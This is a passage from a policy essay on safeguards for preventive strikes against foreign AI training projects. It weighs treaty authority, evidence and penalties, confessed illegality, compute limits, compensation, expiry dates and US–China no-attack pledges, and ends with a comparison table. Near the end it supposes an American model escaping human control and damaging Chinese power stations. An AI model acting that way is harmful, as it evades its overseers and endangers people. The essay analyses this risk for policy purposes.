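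Other groups of states could copy the treaty's form and change what it bans. Russia, for example, accused Ukraine in 2022 of hosting American-backed biological weapons laboratories. It and a few allies could then agree to ban "hostile biological research" everywhere and authorize one another to destroy it. The best protection against this is a large and varied membership. Russia could probably find five governments to sign such a treaty, but not 150 that included its rivals.

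Smaller groups are easier to assemble but give weaker protection. A 2005 essay in The American Interest proposed that if the Security Council failed to act, a regional organization or a coalition of democracies could approve preventive force. A government that could not persuade even its fellow democracies should reconsider, and the essay notes that only three other countries were initially willing to risk their soldiers in Iraq. But it concedes that a regional body may do what its dominant member wants, as when a group of small Caribbean states endorsed the American invasion of Grenada in 1983. If a coalition of democracies approved a strike on China, Beijing would see the coalition as an American alliance and could seek the same kind of endorsement from its own friends.

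### Evidence before, penalties afterwards

*The Preventive Use of Force* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2004) proposes rules to make states more careful about using preventive force, instead of forbidding it. A state that wanted to attack would have to present its evidence to an international body and agree to an assessment afterwards, with penalties if its case turned out to be false. States that blocked a justified action would also have to answer for it. Banta (2018), a critic, counts this among the most sophisticated proposals for licensing preventive war.

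The scheme mainly makes it harder to reuse an excuse, because a later attacker would need evidence as well as a similar story. But presenting evidence is not enough by itself. In February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, played intercepted conversations and showed satellite photographs to the Security Council as proof that Iraq was hiding forbidden weapons. American inspectors reported the following year that the stockpiles did not exist. The US had made a public case before the invasion, and an investigation followed, but there was no penalty for the case being wrong.

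Suppose the government planning the raid on its rival's data center submitted its evidence under this scheme. It could probably prove that the data center exists and is very large. Scher and colleagues describe how sales records, power consumption and satellite images can reveal large groups of chips. It would be harder to show that the chips were training a new model rather than running an existing one. But with the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does, and an engineer who had defected could describe the work. An inspection might settle the question, and if the rival refused to admit inspectors, other governments could count the refusal against it.

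The attacker could not prove that the AI would escape human control. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can confidently predict a new AI's capabilities before it is trained. After the raid, the international body would have to choose between experts who disagreed, with no way to test their claims. So it could fairly penalize the attacker only for false claims about chips and training. An attacking government that truthfully reported an enormous training run would escape penalty, even if the AI would have been harmless.

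Penalties deter dishonest attackers only if investigators can tell them from honest ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the penalty is $50 billion, and that investigators would rule against an honest government 30% of the time and a dishonest one 90% of the time. The honest government expects to lose 0.3 × 50 = $15 billion, and the dishonest one 0.9 × 50 = $45 billion. If the attack is worth $30 billion to each, only the dishonest government holds back. If investigators do no better than a coin toss, each expects to lose $25 billion and both attack. Investigators can tell honest attackers from dishonest ones more reliably when judging evidence about chips than when judging arguments about whether an AI would be controllable.

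Presenting the evidence also warns the target. Iraq could not have moved a reactor, but an AI developer might copy a half-trained model to another site within hours. To present the best evidence, the attacker might have to expose the spy who supplied it. A small group of experts with security clearances could examine secret material quickly, but everyone else would have to trust them.

Making a great power pay would be harder still. After the International Court of Justice ruled in 1986 that the United States owed Nicaragua reparations, Washington refused to pay and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. Nobody could collect a penalty for wrongly blocking an attack if the mistake led to extinction.

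*Governing the Preventive Use of Force* (2005) objects to the scheme on moral grounds, even if it works as designed. A committee's approval would not change the position of a technician who had threatened nobody and died in the raid, so the scheme does not answer McMahan's objection to preventive war. In *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, Buchanan and Keohane later turned to arrangements that states commit to in advance, as a supplement to the Security Council. For AI, such an arrangement would be close to a treaty, with agreed limits on chips and training that investigators could check.

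### Admitting that the act is illegal

If no body will approve an act in time, the actor could admit that it is breaking the law and ask others to excuse it. In *Changing the rules about rules?*, Byers and Chesterman (2009) prefer this to inventing a new right of humanitarian intervention. They note that most international lawyers kept conspicuously silent about whether NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia was strictly legal. They think an openly illegal act, offered as an exception, harms the rule less than a doctrine that makes similar acts legal.

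A new customary rule requires a belief that the conduct is legal, so a state that calls its own act illegal gives evidence against such a rule. Domestic law sometimes takes a similar approach, condemning an act while showing leniency to the desperate person who committed it. In 1884, two shipwrecked English sailors, Dudley and Stephens, killed and ate a dying cabin boy. The court rejected their plea of necessity and sentenced them to death. The Crown then reduced the sentence to six months in prison, without creating an exception to the law against murder.

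Few governments answer to a higher authority that can convict them and then show mercy. On August 4, 1914, the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, told parliament that invading neutral Belgium violated international law, and promised to repair the wrong once Germany had achieved its military goal. His admission left no doubt that the rule protected Belgium, but it didn't restrain his government or shorten the occupation. Before long, German officials were claiming that Belgium had forfeited its neutrality through military talks with Britain, and Germany invaded Belgium again in 1940. This is only one case, so it can't show that such admissions are useless.

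Admitting that an action was illegal also does little to stop others from using the same excuse. NATO governments called Kosovo a special case, and Russia responded by announcing special cases of its own. Byers and Chesterman could reply that their method was never properly tried, because most NATO governments never clearly conceded that the war was illegal. But Russia had little use for NATO's view of the law. It wanted an example of powerful states using force without permission and getting away with it, and Kosovo would have been one even if NATO had openly admitted breaking the law.

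Koh, in *Humanitarian Intervention*, doubts that states can go on regularly intervening without a formal legal justification, and argues that it is time for better law. If exceptions keep happening, a rule that ignores them starts to seem like a pretense, and a narrow legal exception might limit them better. Koh's argument depends on interventions being regular, so it is weaker for AI strikes, which no state is known to have carried out. Byers and Chesterman's approach would probably do less harm for a first strike, though Koh's would be more convincing after a fifth.

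Few governments would choose to confess, though. Confessing could expose their officials to prosecution, make allies reluctant to lend bases and give the victim a legal right to take countermeasures. A confession would be most credible if the government also accepted a penalty, such as paying for the damage.

### Limits built into the act

A narrow trigger for drastic action limits what a later attacker can justify by citing it. "Dangerous AI" could describe almost any project, but a ban on training above 10^24 operations would apply to very few facilities. The paper proposing the draft treaty compares these limits to the 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, since a number is harder to dispute than a word like "dangerous". The draft weakens this advantage by presuming that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.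 The presumption spares investigators from guessing at motives, but it would treat a careless university the same as a secret military project.

Officials would also have to keep lowering the limit if research on better methods continued. According to Scher and colleagues, such methods have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. At that pace, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take fewer than 10^22 in a little over four years, which is below the level at which inspectors would look. The draft therefore restricts this research too. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, already took about four times the banned amount.

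Compensation makes a drastic action expensive for anyone whose real motive is profit. A government that wanted to ruin a competitor would gain much less if it had to pay for the competitor's data center, especially if it had to deposit the money with a neutral body before it struck. The United States and China, the likeliest opponents, have a precedent. American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, killing three people. The United States called the bombing a mistake and paid $28 million for the building and $4.5 million to the victims and their families, but many Chinese people still did not believe it was an accident. More often the attacker pays the injured state nothing, as when Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor.

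The draft's article on Protective Actions does not require compensation. It could reasonably require it for strikes on a state that turned out to be complying, but this would not restrain a government that expects extinction, or a rich one that expects to dominate the AI market.

An expiry date is more useful for an authorization than for an attack, since it cannot undo the destruction of a data center. In September 2001, the US Congress authorized force against those responsible for that month's attacks and set no end date. Presidents of both parties later used the law against groups that did not exist in 2001. A law permitting strikes on AI projects should therefore lapse quickly unless legislators vote to renew it. The draft ties the end of an action to events, such as the surrender of the chips or the coalition's finding that the activity has stopped. This means an attacker does not have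 to quit too early, but it also allows a long campaign against a target that cannot prove it has stopped.

A limit on the actor's own AI program would reveal more about its motives than any other limit. If Washington bombed a Chinese training run and then continued a larger one in Texas, few people would believe that it had acted for everyone's safety. A government that had first halted its own work could also object more credibly when another government attacked a laboratory for commercial reasons.

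That restraint could lose a country its lead in AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. A government that expects to need half a year of diplomacy before it strikes would therefore lose its entire lead while proving its sincerity. The draft treaty avoids this by binding both countries at once. Without a treaty, the state most able to carry out a strike also has the most to lose by pausing first.

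### Removing the reason to strike

All these safeguards assume that someone may eventually attack, but Mazarr would rather give states less reason to. He proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to preempt each other's AI progress, nearly the opposite of the threats in MAIM. Washington could adopt this as official doctrine and be open about its military posture. Mazarr does not expect promises to be enough, because the two governments trust each other too little. He would combine them with better intelligence about AI, continued investment so that neither side falls far behind, and resilience, meaning defenses and backups that let a country withstand an attack or an AI accident.

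Under the payoffs invented earlier, a government held back only if it thought its rival was more than two-thirds likely to hold back too. A believable pledge and resilience both make restraint easier, because the pledge raises the government's estimate of that chance and resilience lowers the threshold. Suppose mutual restraint is still worth 10 but stronger defenses cut the loss from an attack from 20 to 5. Restraint is then worthwhile whenever the chance that the rival holds back is above 5 / 15, or one-third. A government whose confidence had fallen to 60% after a raid elsewhere would now hold back, where previously it would have prepared to strike.

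Through several armed clashes, India and Pakistan have kept their similar promise not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. But they exchange lists of those facilities, while an AI project may be spread across commercial data centers that also serve armies, so the pledge would have to define what it protected. The intelligence that Mazarr wants for reassurance would also help in choosing targets.

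For people who expect AI to escape control, the larger problem is that a pledge protects dangerous projects as well as safe ones. Mazarr can accept this because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with time to respond to each new danger, while Yudkowsky cannot because he expects no second chance. A mutual pledge that covered only projects within the agreed limits could be compatible with the draft treaty, and it would reassure the states that complied.

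The US and Chinese governments have started with a much smaller step. On September 20, 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan that the two countries alert each other to serious AI incidents. The proposal did not include chip export controls, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026) describes a system for incidents that threaten national security and names mistrust as an obstacle. Four days after the proposal, China's commerce ministry confirmed that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI within their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). They agreed to set up a communication channel and hold another round in November, according to a Reuters report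 quoted in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026).

On November 10, Bessent said that President Trump had ordered a dialogue on superintelligence. The dialogue's subjects include how to assess advanced models before release and how to keep humans in charge of them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

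An alert channel could prevent a retaliatory strike based on a mistake. If an American model escaped human control and damaged Chinese power stations, Beijing might think the United States had attacked, and a quick warning could persuade it otherwise. But the channel is useful only if someone answers, and in February 2023 China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. None of the subjects reported so far is a promise to leave each other's AI projects alone. Still, Scher and colleagues include hotlines among the first steps toward their treaty, and officials who have shared warnings about accidents will find it easier to discuss inspections.

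The table compares the safeguards. The entries are rough judgments and assume that governments do what they have promised.

| Safeguard | Stops a new legal rule? | Stops others reusing the excuse? | Reduces fear of attack? | Preserves standing to object? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty authority | No, if it widens self-defense against outsiders | Partly, if membership is broad | Yes, among members | Yes, among members | Outsiders never agreed, and one member may strike alone |
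| Evidence and later penalties | No | Yes, where investigators can check the claims | Partly | Partly | Nobody can test whether the AI would have escaped control |
| Admitting the breach | Yes | No | No | Partly | Powerful states face little punishment for what they admit |
| Narrow trigger | Partly | Partly | Yes, for projects below the limit | No | The limit must fall as AI methods improve |
| Compensation | No | Partly | No | Partly | Rich or desperate governments will pay |
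| Expiry date | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Officials can renew it, and the damage remains |
| Equal limits on the actor's own AI | No | Yes, for self-interested rivals | Partly | Yes | The leading countries are unlikely to pause first |
| Pledge not to attack, with resilience | Yes | Yes, by removing the first example | Yes | Yes | It also protects projects that may be dangerous |
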